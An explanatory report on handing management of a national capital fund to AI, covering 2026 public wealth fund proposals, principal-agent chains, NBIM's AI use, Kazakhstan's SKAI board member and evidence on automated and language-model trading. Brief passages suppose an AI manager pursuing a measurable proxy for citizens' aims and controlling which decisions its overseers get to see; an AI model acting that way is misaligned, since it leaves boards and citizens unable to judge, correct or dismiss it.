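# Delegating the management of a national capital fund to AI systems

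## What a national capital fund is and what its managers decide

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a government owns. The government pays money into it, often from oil or other natural resources, and professional managers invest that money in company shares, bonds, property and other assets. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) describes the fund's basic function as holding and investing a government's savings for the present and future needs of its citizens. Laws set out how money enters the fund, and when and why the government may withdraw it.

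Alaska's Permanent Fund is perhaps the best-known American case. It has collected the state's surplus oil revenue since 1976 and now holds about $91 billion. The state uses the fund to support its budget when oil prices fall, and since 1982 the fund has also paid residents a dividend. By Schena's figures, the dividend peaked at more than $3,200 a person in 2022 and is $1,200 for 2026.

A national capital fund would take this idea much further. It is hypothetical for now, but it would own most of the economy, holding shares and other productive assets for all citizens. Its size would change the work of managing it. A fund that owns 1 percent of a company can sell its shares if it dislikes how the directors run the business, but one that owns 60 percent of nearly every company mostly cannot, because nobody else has enough money to buy them. It has to improve the companies it already owns. Its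 votes would settle questions that a small shareholder can only influence. It would also own competitors in most markets, so when one company takes customers from another, the fund may end up no richer.

AI systems might choose a national capital fund's investments and use its ownership rights better than human staff could. But the citizens who own the fund would then have a portfolio that no person fully understands, and the usual ways of overseeing public investment (mandates, boards, audits and dismissals) might no longer work.

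### The proposals of 2026

AI has also brought public funds back into political debate. If machines do more of the work, more income goes to the people who own them. Gardels makes this case for spreading ownership in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, and notes that the richest tenth of Americans own 93 percent of all equities.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, called for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake. The fund could invest in diversified, long-term assets, including AI companies and other firms that adopt AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. The passage on the fund, which Gardels quotes at length, doesn't specify its size or who would manage it, and leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out together where the money would come from. OpenAI called its ideas "early and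 exploratory". In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) criticized the mechanisms as vague and objected that the fund would tie social programs to the AI industry's success.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has separately suggested that companies above a certain valuation give a fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value every year. If the fund never sells, and each year's new shares make up 2.5 percent of the enlarged total, it would own 1 − 0.975ⁿ of a company after *n* years. That is about 22 percent after ten years and more than half after about 28. A levy of this kind could therefore produce something close to a national capital fund within a generation, at least among large companies.

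The talks between OpenAI and the US government concern a much smaller holding. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026), OpenAI would donate the shares to a public wealth fund, and other American AI companies would hand over similar stakes, though none had agreed to. The dollar figure is based on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. In early July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. The choice affects management because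 a fund would put the shares under one manager, while accounts would spread ownership over millions of people.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a compulsory version in June. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), which described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5 percent annual dividend would give everyone in America more than $1,000. It also says that a seven-member commission would run the fund. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The announcement incorrectly says that if the companies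 lost value, they would bear the losses and the federal government would not. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but a fund that owns half the stock bears half of any fall in its value, and citizens' dividends would probably shrink as a result.

About seven in ten Americans supported the 50 percent transfer in a June survey that Schena cites. But Sanders's fund would own half of one industry, far less than most of an economy.

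Even a small government stake in a company can create a conflict of interest, and the problem grows with the size of the stake. Axios pointed out that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit the release of OpenAI's models. Americans had a related argument in the 1930s over how to invest the reserves of Social Security, the public pension system. A Hoover Institution essay recounts that many supporters of the New Deal shared their opponents' worry about putting so much money under political control, and that the resulting compromise kept the reserves in special Treasury securities rather than company shares.

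### From citizens to companies

Citizens would own a national capital fund without running it. Several bodies would stand between them and the companies it invests in, each acting on behalf of the one above. Norway's oil fund has roughly this structure, with the central bank providing both the board and the manager.

| Link in the chain | What it can order | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | Elect or remove legislators | Published reports, press coverage, the size of any dividend |
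| Legislature | Pass the law on the fund's purpose, income, withdrawals and appointments | Annual reports, testimony at hearings, auditors' findings |
| Ministry | Write the mandate, the binding instruction on what to aim for and within what limits | Regular figures on return and risk, answers to its questions |
| Board | Hire and dismiss the manager, set tighter limits, reserve large decisions for itself | Internal papers and forecasts, most of which the manager prepares |
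| Manager | Buy, sell, finance and vote | Market data, company accounts, conversations with directors |
| Company directors | Choose executives and approve strategy | Company records and whatever the executives tell them |

People further down the chain receive more specific orders and have more detailed knowledge of the fund. Citizens, who have the strongest claim on the fund, know the least about it. Sanders's commission would shorten the chain somewhat, since the commissioners would manage the fund and cast its votes themselves.

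Economists call this difficulty the principal–agent problem. A principal relies on an agent whose aims differ from its own and who knows things the principal cannot observe. In the simplest version, the agent chooses an action *a*, and the principal sees only a result *y* = *a* + *e*, where *e* is luck. From the result alone, the principal cannot tell whether a bad year came from carelessness or bad luck, or whether a good year came from a reckless choice that happened to succeed. Principals try to cope by tying pay to results, monitoring the agent, limiting what it may do and threatening to dismiss it. In the chain from citizens to companies, each body in the middle is an agent of the one above it and a principal to the one below, so errors and evasions can accumulate along the way.

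An AI manager would take over the powers in one row of the table and leave everyone else's formal powers unchanged. But some of the usual remedies would weaken, because bonuses and the fear of dismissal work on people who want money and careers. Control would depend more on how developers trained the AI, the limits placed on it and monitoring. Even if it were never lazy or corrupt, it might pursue some measurable stand-in for what citizens want. The board gets most of its information from the manager, so it could have the power to dismiss the AI but no good way to tell when to use it.

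### What the manager decides

Managing the fund involves several jobs, and a system that does one well may do another poorly. Most are investment decisions. The broadest is the asset mix, which is how much of the fund to hold in shares, bonds, property and other assets, and in which countries and industries. Ministries and boards usually set most of this mix and let the manager depart from it within limits. In a fund that owned most of the economy, changing the mix between industries would come close to deciding which industries grow.

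Within the mix, the manager selects particular assets, such as one steelmaker over another. It then trades, trying to get a good price on each purchase or sale without moving the market against itself. Trading is the easiest of these jobs to check because a manager does it thousands of times and can compare each price with the market within minutes, while selection takes years to judge.

Financing new firms takes even longer, since a young company may need a decade to succeed or fail. Today, a founder turned down by one investor can try another. If a single fund supplied most of the capital, its refusal could end the business, and nobody would find out whether the refusal was a mistake.

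Valuing unlisted assets is a separate skill. Shares that do not trade on an exchange have no daily price, so the manager has to estimate their value from accounts, forecasts and occasional deals. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation came from a funding round in March, and the $42.6 billion figure for the 5 percent stake is only as reliable as that valuation. A manager that estimates the value of its own holdings is also partly assessing its own performance.

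The remaining decisions concern ownership. Shareholders vote on directors, mergers and executive pay, and a large enough shareholder can choose the directors outright. Many investors treat voting as a side task, but it could be the main task for a national capital fund, because a fund that cannot easily sell its shares has few other ways to deal with a badly run company. Voting power does not always match the size of a stake. The Next Web notes that OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has legal control of the business with 26 percent of it, and that nobody has settled what votes a government stake would carry. Sen. Bernie Sanders wants the votes as much as the money, and his office's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* calls for equal representation on each company's board.

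These jobs also interfere with one another. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Semafor that AI companies are unlikely to pay normal dividends for a very long time. If they paid none, Sanders's fund would have to raise its 5 percent payout some other way, most obviously by selling $350 billion of shares in the first year. Selling those shares would reduce its stake in the companies from 50 percent to 47.5 percent, and the public would lose its power to block a vote single-handedly.

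### Four degrees of delegation

Public funds in Norway and Kazakhstan already use AI, but "using AI" can mean anything from a research tool to a manager that acts without prior approval. To compare these uses, suppose a fund owns 60 percent of a railway equipment company. Profits have fallen for three years, other shareholders have proposed replacing all nine directors, and the vote is in 21 days. An AI system has studied the company and concluded that the board should be replaced.

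1. The AI advises. It gives its analysis to the fund's staff, who weigh it against other evidence, reach their own decision and cast the vote. The system is an adviser at this point and not yet an AI manager.

2. The AI acts after approval. It decides how to vote and prepares the ballot, but the ballot goes out only when an authorised person signs. If nobody signs within the 21 days, the fund does not vote.

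3. The AI acts subject to veto. It tells the fund's board on day 7 that it will vote against the directors on day 14. If nobody objects in that week, the directors lose their seats.

4. The AI acts alone. It votes and reports afterwards. Officials who disagree can ask for another shareholders' meeting and try to restore the old directors, some of whom may have taken other jobs by then, while the new board has started to make changes.

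If the AI system can only advise or needs approval to act, the directors stay in place when people do nothing. If it can act unless people veto it, the directors are removed when nobody objects, so the week for objections protects the public only if somebody competent examines the case in that time.

The number of votes makes it hard for people to oversee an AI manager's decisions. A fund that owns shares in 5,000 companies, each of which puts ten questions to its shareholders every year, has 50,000 votes to cast annually. A committee that properly examined 20 of them every working day would get through about 5,000, or a tenth. It would have to approve the rest without reading them or, if it only had a veto, in practice let the AI decide them alone. The fund could reserve the committee's time for the most important decisions, such as replacing a board, but someone has to select those, and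 if the AI manager does, it also decides what people get to see.

There are roughly three views on how much to delegate. Supporters of delegation argue that an AI manager would be skilled and impartial, since it could read the accounts of every company in the fund and has no voters to please or friends to put on boards. Opponents answer that choosing who runs most of a country's companies is a form of political power, which citizens should give only to people they can question and remove, even if an AI manager would earn higher returns. Others would delegate in stages, perhaps starting with trading and letting the AI manager take on more, or act with less supervision, as its record improves. This may be a sensible compromise, but it assumes that success at trading is evidence of good judgment about directors, and that officials could take a job back after the people who used to do it have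 left.

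## How public funds use AI now

Staff at Norway's oil fund use AI all day but make the investment decisions themselves. By contrast, Kazakhstan's government has given an AI system a seat and a vote on the board of the state holding company, Samruk-Kazyna, though little is public about how the system uses them.

### Norway's oil fund

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), part of Norway's central bank, runs the Government Pension Fund Global with about 680 employees. In *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen (2026), told parliament in May that all of them use AI every day. The fund was worth more than NOK 21,000 billion, or about $2.1 trillion, at the end of 2025. It holds shares in around 7,200 companies, more than ten for every employee, so NBIM has a lot of reading that it can give to software.

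Some of that reading concerns companies the fund has just bought. When its benchmark stock index adds companies, NBIM has to check them for problems such as forced labour, corruption and fraud. Commercial data often barely covers small firms in emerging markets, and news of a scandal may have appeared only in a local paper. NBIM has used language models for this work since 2025, according to RTÉ's *Norway's wealth fund using AI to screen for ESG risks* (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance). The models search public information on each new holding and flag possible problems within 24 hours of the purchase. NBIM says that "in multiple instances" it sold such companies before the wider market reacted. Its statement doesn't include how many it sold, an estimate of the losses avoided, how many warnings were false or how many bad companies the models missed.

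About half the staff of Norway's wealth fund write their own tools with Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, and the fund's daily work now partly depends on it. Reuters' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* reports that they mostly use these tools to gather information, for example to monitor companies for financial risk, prepare for meetings or rehearse a contract negotiation. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Strategy 28*, its plan for the years to 2028, also proposes using language models in forensic accounting, so that the fund can hold less of the companies it expects to do badly. All of these tools advise the people who make the decisions, but they also have some influence over which decisions come up, because a portfolio manager may never consider a company that the models don't flag.

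Software has more freedom in trading. NBIM handles 49 million transactions a year, and software completes 98 percent of them. That is roughly 190,000 every working day, too many for people to approve individually, so the software acts alone in this narrow job, although people still choose what the fund owns. Much of this software may not be AI. The strategy uses the word "automated" without defining it, and the word would cover a program that splits a large order into small ones by a fixed rule. Reuters mentions one definite use of AI in trading, analysing whether to trade now or wait.

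It is less clear how long people will keep making the decisions. In its strategy, NBIM plans "digital colleagues" for routine tasks but promises that "technology will augment our judgment, not replace it". In March 2026 Stian Kirkeberg, NBIM's head of machine learning and AI, told Reuters that the fund would at some stage trust an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to make some of the decisions while "we just monitor what it does". Fund officials said NBIM was not doing this yet because the tools still make errors.

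If an agent decides and a person monitors, the agent has replaced that person's judgment on that decision. The two statements are therefore consistent only if the promise covers the larger decisions rather than every decision. "Monitor" is also vague, since it could mean that staff see a decision in time to veto it or only after the agent has acted alone. Kirkeberg spoke only of "some of the decisions" and set no date.

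Tangen sees less need to hurry, since a long-term investor doesn't compete on speed the way a high-frequency trader does. He expects the headcount to stay near 700 while jobs move from administration to investment. NBIM would then still have people who could take decisions back from an AI manager, as long as they stay in practice. The fund was recruiting for its AI group in October 2026, when Digi.no's *Mannstungt i oljefondets KI-satsing* (2026) reported 119 applicants, only 12 of them women.

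### Kazakhstan's digital director

Samruk-Kazyna, with $96 billion in assets, is much smaller than Norway's fund but resembles a national capital fund more closely. It controls Kazakhstan's national companies in oil, uranium, electricity, railways and telecommunications, while Norway's fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. Kazakhstan's government is Samruk-Kazyna's only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs its board.

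On 26 September 2025 the government elected SKAI, short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence, to that board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced it as an independent digital member with voting rights. It can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters, according to Marabai (2025), in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*

SKAI is based on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model. Samruk-Kazyna loaded it with the board's decisions since 2008, the fund's internal rules, and outside regulations. Officials call this training but don't explain the method. Developers may have used the documents to adjust the model itself, or they may have let it look them up as needed. The difference matters because a system that looks things up can show directors the passage it relied on. In either case, much of SKAI's material records what earlier boards did,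 so the system may repeat habits that the government wants to end.

Bana and Julka (2026) explain in *The rise of AI board members* that a board might want such a system so that directors can check public filings, industry benchmarks and old board papers for themselves instead of relying on managers. SKAI is not very independent, however, because it runs on Al Farabium, a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's own companies. This keeps the data in the country, but it also means that a company the board supervises hosts one of the board's members. A related problem, the media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News, is that people write SKAI's prompts and the public will never know how they word them.

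Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, a chapter of the annual report, records that SKAI attended six of the seven board meetings between its election and the end of 2025. It probably missed the first. KASE's *SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors decides to issue 10 common shares* (2025), a stock exchange notice, mentions a board decision on 2 October, but Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) describes a mid-October meeting as the first in which SKAI took part. The annual report attributes all members' absences, including SKAI's, to "objective reasons".

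At its first board meeting, SKAI reported that procurement from domestic producers had risen 75 percent in a year, to 721 billion tenge, and forecast that it would comfortably exceed the annual plan. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025), the source for these details, mentions no vote by SKAI.

No published record appears to show how SKAI has voted or whether it has ever dissented. The board decides by simple majority, and neither the annual report nor the exchange notice gives a breakdown of the votes. There also appears to be no published rule on who is liable if SKAI's vote contributes to a loss. Ospanov (2025) points out in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* that Kazakh company law allows only natural persons to be directors, so even SKAI's right to sit on the board is in doubt.

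SKAI joined a board of six people, so its vote could have broken a three–three tie. With seven people on the board, as there were by May 2026, its vote can change the result only when they split four to three. The board held only five meetings in person in 2025 and 16 in absentia, with directors returning ballots, so SKAI must have taken part in at least one absentee vote. Ospanov asks who would sign SKAI's ballot. If an employee fills it in after reading SKAI's analysis, the vote may be the employee's rather than SKAI's.

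Samruk-Kazyna's descriptions of SKAI's job also vary. According to the annual report, the board uses AI to process information, analyse data and prepare recommendations, which is an adviser's work. *Board of Directors*, part of the fund's sustainability report, lists SKAI as one of the eight members but not as one of the four independent directors, although the original announcement called SKAI independent too. Formally, SKAI acts alone as a manager when it casts its one vote out of eight, but from what the fund has published, it mostly advises.

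Private investors have used AI both as a voter and as an observer. Bana and Julka trace AI voting on investments back to Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital fund, in 2014. International Holding Company, a listed investment company in Abu Dhabi, appointed an AI observer called Aiden Insight in 2024 and gave it no vote. The observer can analyse data and risks for the directors, and it is clear that the directors make the decisions. There is some evidence that AI helps most in this advisory role. Bana and Julka describe an experiment in which researchers brought AI into executive meetings at the Austrian company Giesswein and found it most useful for interrupting fixed ways of thinking and slowing decisions down, and less useful for supplying answers.

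SKAI still had its seat in September 2026. *Inside Kazakhstan's push to become a regional AI centre* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reprinted that month by Dominican Republic Post, described it appearing at a directors' meeting as a smiling young woman on a screen. On 1 December the government appointed a new head of the fund, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev called for major reform. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that Tokayev complained of corruption, bureaucracy and ineffective boards of directors. He also said that 57 percent of the fund's non-competitive procurement was between its own companies, and that the fund had a conflict of interest because it writes the procurement rules, makes the purchases and checks its own compliance.

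A year earlier, SKAI had given the board encouraging procurement figures. It may also have raised the conflict of interest, but the government's account of the meeting doesn't mention that. According to Aq Zhaiyq's *Работу руководства «Самрук-Қазына» проверят до 31 марта 2027 года по поручению Токаева*, Tokayev told the new management that AI must not become a toy and gave the government until 31 March 2027 to review the performance of the fund's managers.

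### Results and targets

Both funds have published figures about AI, some of which are results and others hopes. The Norwegian figures below come from Tangen's speech and the strategy, and the Kazakh ones from Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*.

| Fund | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NBIM | Trading costs down 30 percent, or NOK 4.8 billion, between 2023 and 2025 | Reported saving from several measures, including AI |
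| NBIM | Productivity up more than 20 percent | Survey of employees |
| NBIM | Half as many manual processes | Target |
| Samruk-Kazyna | 12,000 extra tonnes of oil, worth 1.5 billion tenge, in 2025 | Reported result of one AI system |
| Samruk-Kazyna | Economic gain of 711 billion tenge by 2030 | Projection |
| Samruk-Kazyna | Up to 70 percent of decisions taken with AI support within two years | Target |

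The trading saving is the most solid of the Norwegian figures, but Tangen called AI only "a significant component" of it and did not say how much it contributed. NBIM has other ways to cut trading costs, such as trading less, holding shares for longer and handling more trades inside the fund. The saving is also small, at about 0.02 percent of the fund's value. In 2025 the fund earned 0.28 percentage points less than its benchmark, a shortfall of more than NOK 50 billion, mainly because its property investments did badly. Better investment decisions could therefore be worth far more than cheaper trading. Tangen told parliament that AI is helping staff make better decisions, but gave no figure.

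The productivity gain is weaker evidence because it comes from employees' reports of their own AI use. They had some reason to overstate it, since management had set a target of 20 percent and Tangen has called companies that ignore AI "complete morons".

Samruk-Kazyna's clearest result from AI is in its oilfields. A system called ABAI helps engineers plan where to inject water to push out more oil, and it cut the time needed to prepare such a decision from 40 hours to two. Samruk-Kazyna projects a gain of 326 billion tenge from ABAI by 2030, more than 200 times the gain it reported for 2025. It appears to have published no comparable result for SKAI's work on the board.

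The 70 percent target applies to SKAI Assistant, a platform that combines more than 35 AI agents for work such as hiring, procurement and finance. Samruk-Kazyna planned to extend the platform to its companies from 2026. The target doesn't mean that SKAI will decide 70 percent of the matters before the board. Samruk-Kazyna doesn't define "AI support", so a manager who asks for a summary and ignores it might count the same as one who approves a recommendation without reading it.

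A better test would compare how well SKAI's recommendations and the directors' decisions turned out. Bana and Julka suggest that boards use AI to re-examine old decisions, and Samruk-Kazyna has 17 years of them on file. The fund could give SKAI only the papers that directors had at the time and ask what it would have done. Some outcomes might already have reached the model through later board papers or news in its training data. Testing SKAI on new decisions would be fairer, provided that someone recorded its answer before the directors voted.

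## What automated investing has achieved and where it has failed

Private investors have let software make investment decisions for decades, so their record offers far more evidence than Norway's or Kazakhstan's. On average, software has picked investments about as well as professional managers. One fund has done much better for thirty years, but a trading program at another firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

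### How software turns data into trades

A quantitative fund follows written rules. Researchers choose measurable features of each company, such as how cheap its shares are relative to its profits or how much their price has risen in the past year. A program then gives each share a score, often a weighted sum *s* = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …, where each *x* is a feature and each *b* is a weight estimated from past returns. A second program, called an optimiser, uses the scores to look for the portfolio with the highest expected return after a penalty for risk and trading costs. People design the rules but rarely approve individual trades.

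Robo-advisers offer the public a simpler service. A customer answers questions about age, savings and tolerance for losses, and the software assigns a ready-made mix, such as 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds, usually through cheap index funds. When price changes shift the mix from those proportions, the software sells some of what has risen and buys what has fallen. Most robo-advisers don't try to predict which companies will do well.

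In an agent built on a language model, ordinary software puts prices, news and current holdings into a prompt, the model replies with orders, and the software checks them and sends them to a broker. For example, the agents that Wang (2026) tested in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* received data on 56 large US stocks after every fifth trading day and could hold up to ten of them. Unlike a quantitative fund's fixed formula, a language model can give different orders when it receives the same data twice.

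### Quantitative funds and the limits of size

The broadest comparison of rules and human judgment covers hedge funds. *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared the returns after fees of more than 9,000 funds from 1996 to 2014. It classed them as systematic, meaning run by rules, or discretionary, meaning run by people's decisions, based on whether their descriptions contained words such as "algorithm" or "statistical". It then subtracted what an investor could have earned from simple, well-known strategies. Among funds that invest in shares, the remaining return was 1.1 percent a year for systematic funds and 1.2 percent for discretionary ones. Among macro funds, which bet on things like currencies and interest rates, it was 4.9 percent for systematic funds and 1.6 percent for discretionary ones, but the systematic funds' returns were more than twice as volatile,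 which accounts for much of the gap.

All four authors had worked for or advised Man Group, which sells systematic funds, though a near-tie does little to promote them. They also found that the gap between good and bad funds was about the same in both groups, so a ministry that decided to use software would still have to work out which software was good.

Human managers may have an advantage when conditions change. According to CFA Institute, Simona Abis studied US equity mutual funds from 2000 to 2017 and found that quantitative funds did better outside recessions and worse during them. A likely reason is that rules estimated from past data adapt slowly when the economy stops resembling that data.

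The main exception is Medallion, a fund run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies. Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) puts its average return from 1988 to 2018 at 66 percent a year before fees and 39 percent after them. Renaissance closed the fund to outsiders and kept it at around $10 billion by paying out profits. The firm's funds for outside investors are much larger, hold shares for longer and have done far less well. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained 76 percent, while the firm's main outside equity fund lost about a fifth of its value.

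Size is one reason for the gap. A large order moves the price against the buyer. A common estimate of this cost, which Wang also uses, is the stock's daily volatility multiplied by the square root of the order's fraction of daily trading. Suppose a program finds trades that earn 0.3 percent before this cost, in stocks that typically move 2 percent a day. An order for 1 percent of a day's trading costs 0.2 percent and leaves a profit of 0.1 percent, while an order for 2.25 percent costs 0.3 percent and leaves no profit. Total profit is highest at 1 percent of a day's trading, and larger orders make less money.

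Even if a much larger fund could copy Medallion exactly, the profit would be small relative to the fund's size. A return of 66 percent on $10 billion is $6.6 billion, or about 0.3 percent of the value of Norway's fund.

### Robo-advisers and a machine analyst

Robo-advice helps most when the investor starts with a poorly balanced portfolio. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019), D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi followed customers of an Indian brokerage that introduced a portfolio tool in 2015. The tool calculated a better-balanced mix of shares and could place the trades at a click. People who choose such a tool may differ from those who don't, so the researchers also compared customers who answered a call from the brokerage about the tool with customers who were called but didn't answer.

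After they began using an automated investing tool, customers who had held only a few stocks diversified, took less risk and earned better returns. Those who already held more than ten gained little and traded more. In both groups, the tool reduced common mistakes, such as selling winners too early and keeping losers too long.

Ed deHaan of Stanford and three colleagues found a much larger potential gain for professionals. They built an "AI analyst" that used public information to adjust the portfolios of more than 3,300 mutual funds every quarter from 1990 to 2020. It was a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers retrained it every year on a growing set of past data with 170 variables, according to CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025). It beat 93 percent of the human managers, Benzinga reports. The average gain was $17.1 million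 a quarter, compared with average fees of $3.6 million. Walsh (2025) reports that the researchers spent 12 months looking for a mistake and found none.

But nobody traded on these recommendations. Random forests took their modern form in 2001, so a manager in the early 1990s could not have used this one. If thousands of funds had followed it, they would have bid up the same shares and lost much of the gain.

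### Language models in live markets

Since mid-2025, several teams have let language-model agents trade at live prices, usually with simulated money. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) compared 21 models, and *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ran six models in three markets. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested four agent designs on two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. *NEXTFUND* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) followed eight models through the first half of 2026.

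*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, which covered 3,505 accounts whose owners let an agent trade memecoins, a highly speculative type of cryptocurrency, with real money. The paper also covers a second group of agents, most of which traded contracts on cryptocurrency prices with imaginary money.

| Test | Period | Assets | Comparison | Result | Trading costs |
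|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 18 August–24 October 2025 | 15 US stocks | No index in the main results | All 21 models gained, by 1.8 to 6.3 percent | Ignored |
| Fan and colleagues | 1 October–7 November 2025 | Nasdaq-100 stocks | Index fund, up 1.9 percent | Three of six models beat it | Ignored |
| Fan and colleagues | 1 October–7 November 2025 | 50 large Chinese stocks | Index, up 1.7 percent | No model beat it | Ignored |
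| Fan and colleagues | 1–14 November 2025 | Ten cryptocurrencies | Index, down 14.3 percent | One of six models lost less | Ignored |
| Qian and colleagues | Two months in 2025 | Tesla shares | Buying and holding, up 46.9 percent | An agent using GPT-4.1 gained 40.8 percent | Ignored |
| Li and colleagues | January–March 2026 | Seven US stocks | No index in the main results | All eight models lost, by 2.9 to 11.9 percent | Included |
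| Li and colleagues | April–June 2026 | The same seven stocks | No index in the main results | All eight models gained, by 0.2 to 12.2 percent | Included |
| Barton and colleagues | 26 February–18 March 2026 | 12 memecoins | Breaking even | 16.2 percent of accounts made a profit | Included, at 2.3 percent a trade |
| Barton and colleagues | One week in August 2026 | Contracts on cryptocurrency prices | Human traders, 53 percent of them in profit | 15 percent of agents in profit | Fees only |

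Some agents beat an index in a particular market and month, but their success did not last or carry over to other markets. In tests by Li and colleagues, the best model in the second quarter had been the second worst in the first. Models that were better in general were not much better at investing. Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between models' stock returns and their scores on LMArena, a popular ranking of chatbots. When their 21 models also bet on a prediction market, 17 lost money.

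Qu and Chen (2026), in *CLQT*, ran a longer test with trading costs, replaying the year from June 2025 to June 2026. Their agents usually beat cautious portfolios, such as one with 60 percent in shares and 40 percent in bonds, but did not clearly beat the S&P 500, the main US share index. In one configuration they studied closely, the agent earned about as much for the risk it took as an S&P 500 fund, and its largest fall was 4.1 percent, compared with 8.9 percent for the fund. The agent did no worse when they removed most of its analytical tools. They credit the lower risk mainly to fixed limits on the portfolio.

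In a four-week live trial, Qu and Chen also found that the software had recorded 17 failed responses from two models as decisions to hold their portfolios unchanged. One model had run out of room to finish its answers, and the other had replied in the wrong format. The failures stopped after a repair. A public fund could easily mistake such errors for deliberate decisions not to trade.

### Why good results can mislead

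A good return over a few weeks may be luck. When Wang ran the same model twice, changing only the random seed, the two results differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points. The best and worst models' average returns in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a single run is weak evidence of which model is better.

The choice of stocks can also inflate a test's results. Wang's 56 companies are large today, and holding equal amounts of all of them would have returned 40.1 percent in 2020, compared with 17.2 percent for an S&P 500 fund. An investor in January 2020 could not have known which companies would stay large.

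Testing a language model on past markets can also mislead because the model may have read about the period during training. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. The model got the direction right 75 percent of the time, and its ranking of the stocks had a correlation of 0.69 with the true ranking. For dates after its training ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could be chance. A test can also mislead if it uses news before it was published. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date, a simple rule for trading on them earned 0.32 percent per trade, but many of the headlines had come out in the evening, after the closing price at which the rule was assumed to trade. When the rule could act only after publication, it lost 0.07 percent per trade.

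Sometimes the AI isn't responsible for the return. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading system built with language-model analysts, but its practice account ran entirely on the system's rule-based fallbacks, without the language models. The account gained 34.5 percent in under six months, while an S&P 500 fund gained 14.4 percent. At one point, the account fell 26.8 percent from its peak.

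The models' performance also depends on market conditions. Zhao, Chen and Su (2026), in *PORTBENCH*, tested whether ten models could earn more for the risk they took than a portfolio split equally among all available assets. The models did so in 54.2 percent of 120 tests, but the figure was 90 percent in 2015–16 and zero in the falling market of 2022.

Wang's test is the most careful of these. It covers 91 runs in three periods, after costs, and separates returns explained by the market and common investing styles from the remainder, which investors call alpha. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3 percent a year. The agents' trades did no better than random picks from the same industry, and giving the agents another company's headlines made no measurable difference. In the 2020 crash, the agents held 69 percent of their money in stocks at the market's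 peak, 14 percent at the bottom and only 42 percent at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

Wang tested small and mid-sized models, and none of these trials included the best models of late 2026. Those models may well do better, but other investors can use them too, and a forecast is worth much less once everyone has it.

### August 2007: too many similar funds

In the second week of August 2007, many quantitative funds suffered record losses even though the S&P 500 ended the week higher. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo investigated in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). They could not see the funds' books, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same kind, which buys yesterday's losing shares and bets against yesterday's winners. It lost 6.85 percent in the three days from 7 to 9 August, then gained 5.92 percent on the 10th. They think the losses happened roughly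 like this:

1. Competition had reduced profits. The simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38 percent a day in 1995 but only 0.13 percent in 2007, and funds borrowed more to keep their returns up.
2. At least one large fund had to raise cash quickly, perhaps because it had lost money on mortgage investments, and it closed its positions in shares.
3. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned. It also bought back shares it had bet against, which raised the prices of shares that the other funds were betting against too.
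4. Those funds then had to reduce their own positions. If a fund has $8 of positions for every $1 of its own money, a 3 percent loss on the positions costs it 24 cents of that dollar. It has to close more than a fifth of its positions to restore the old ratio, which pushes prices further.
5. Once the selling eased, prices rebounded. Funds that had sold missed much of the recovery.

A fund could have checked its own portfolio thoroughly without seeing this danger, which came from what other funds held and how much they had borrowed.

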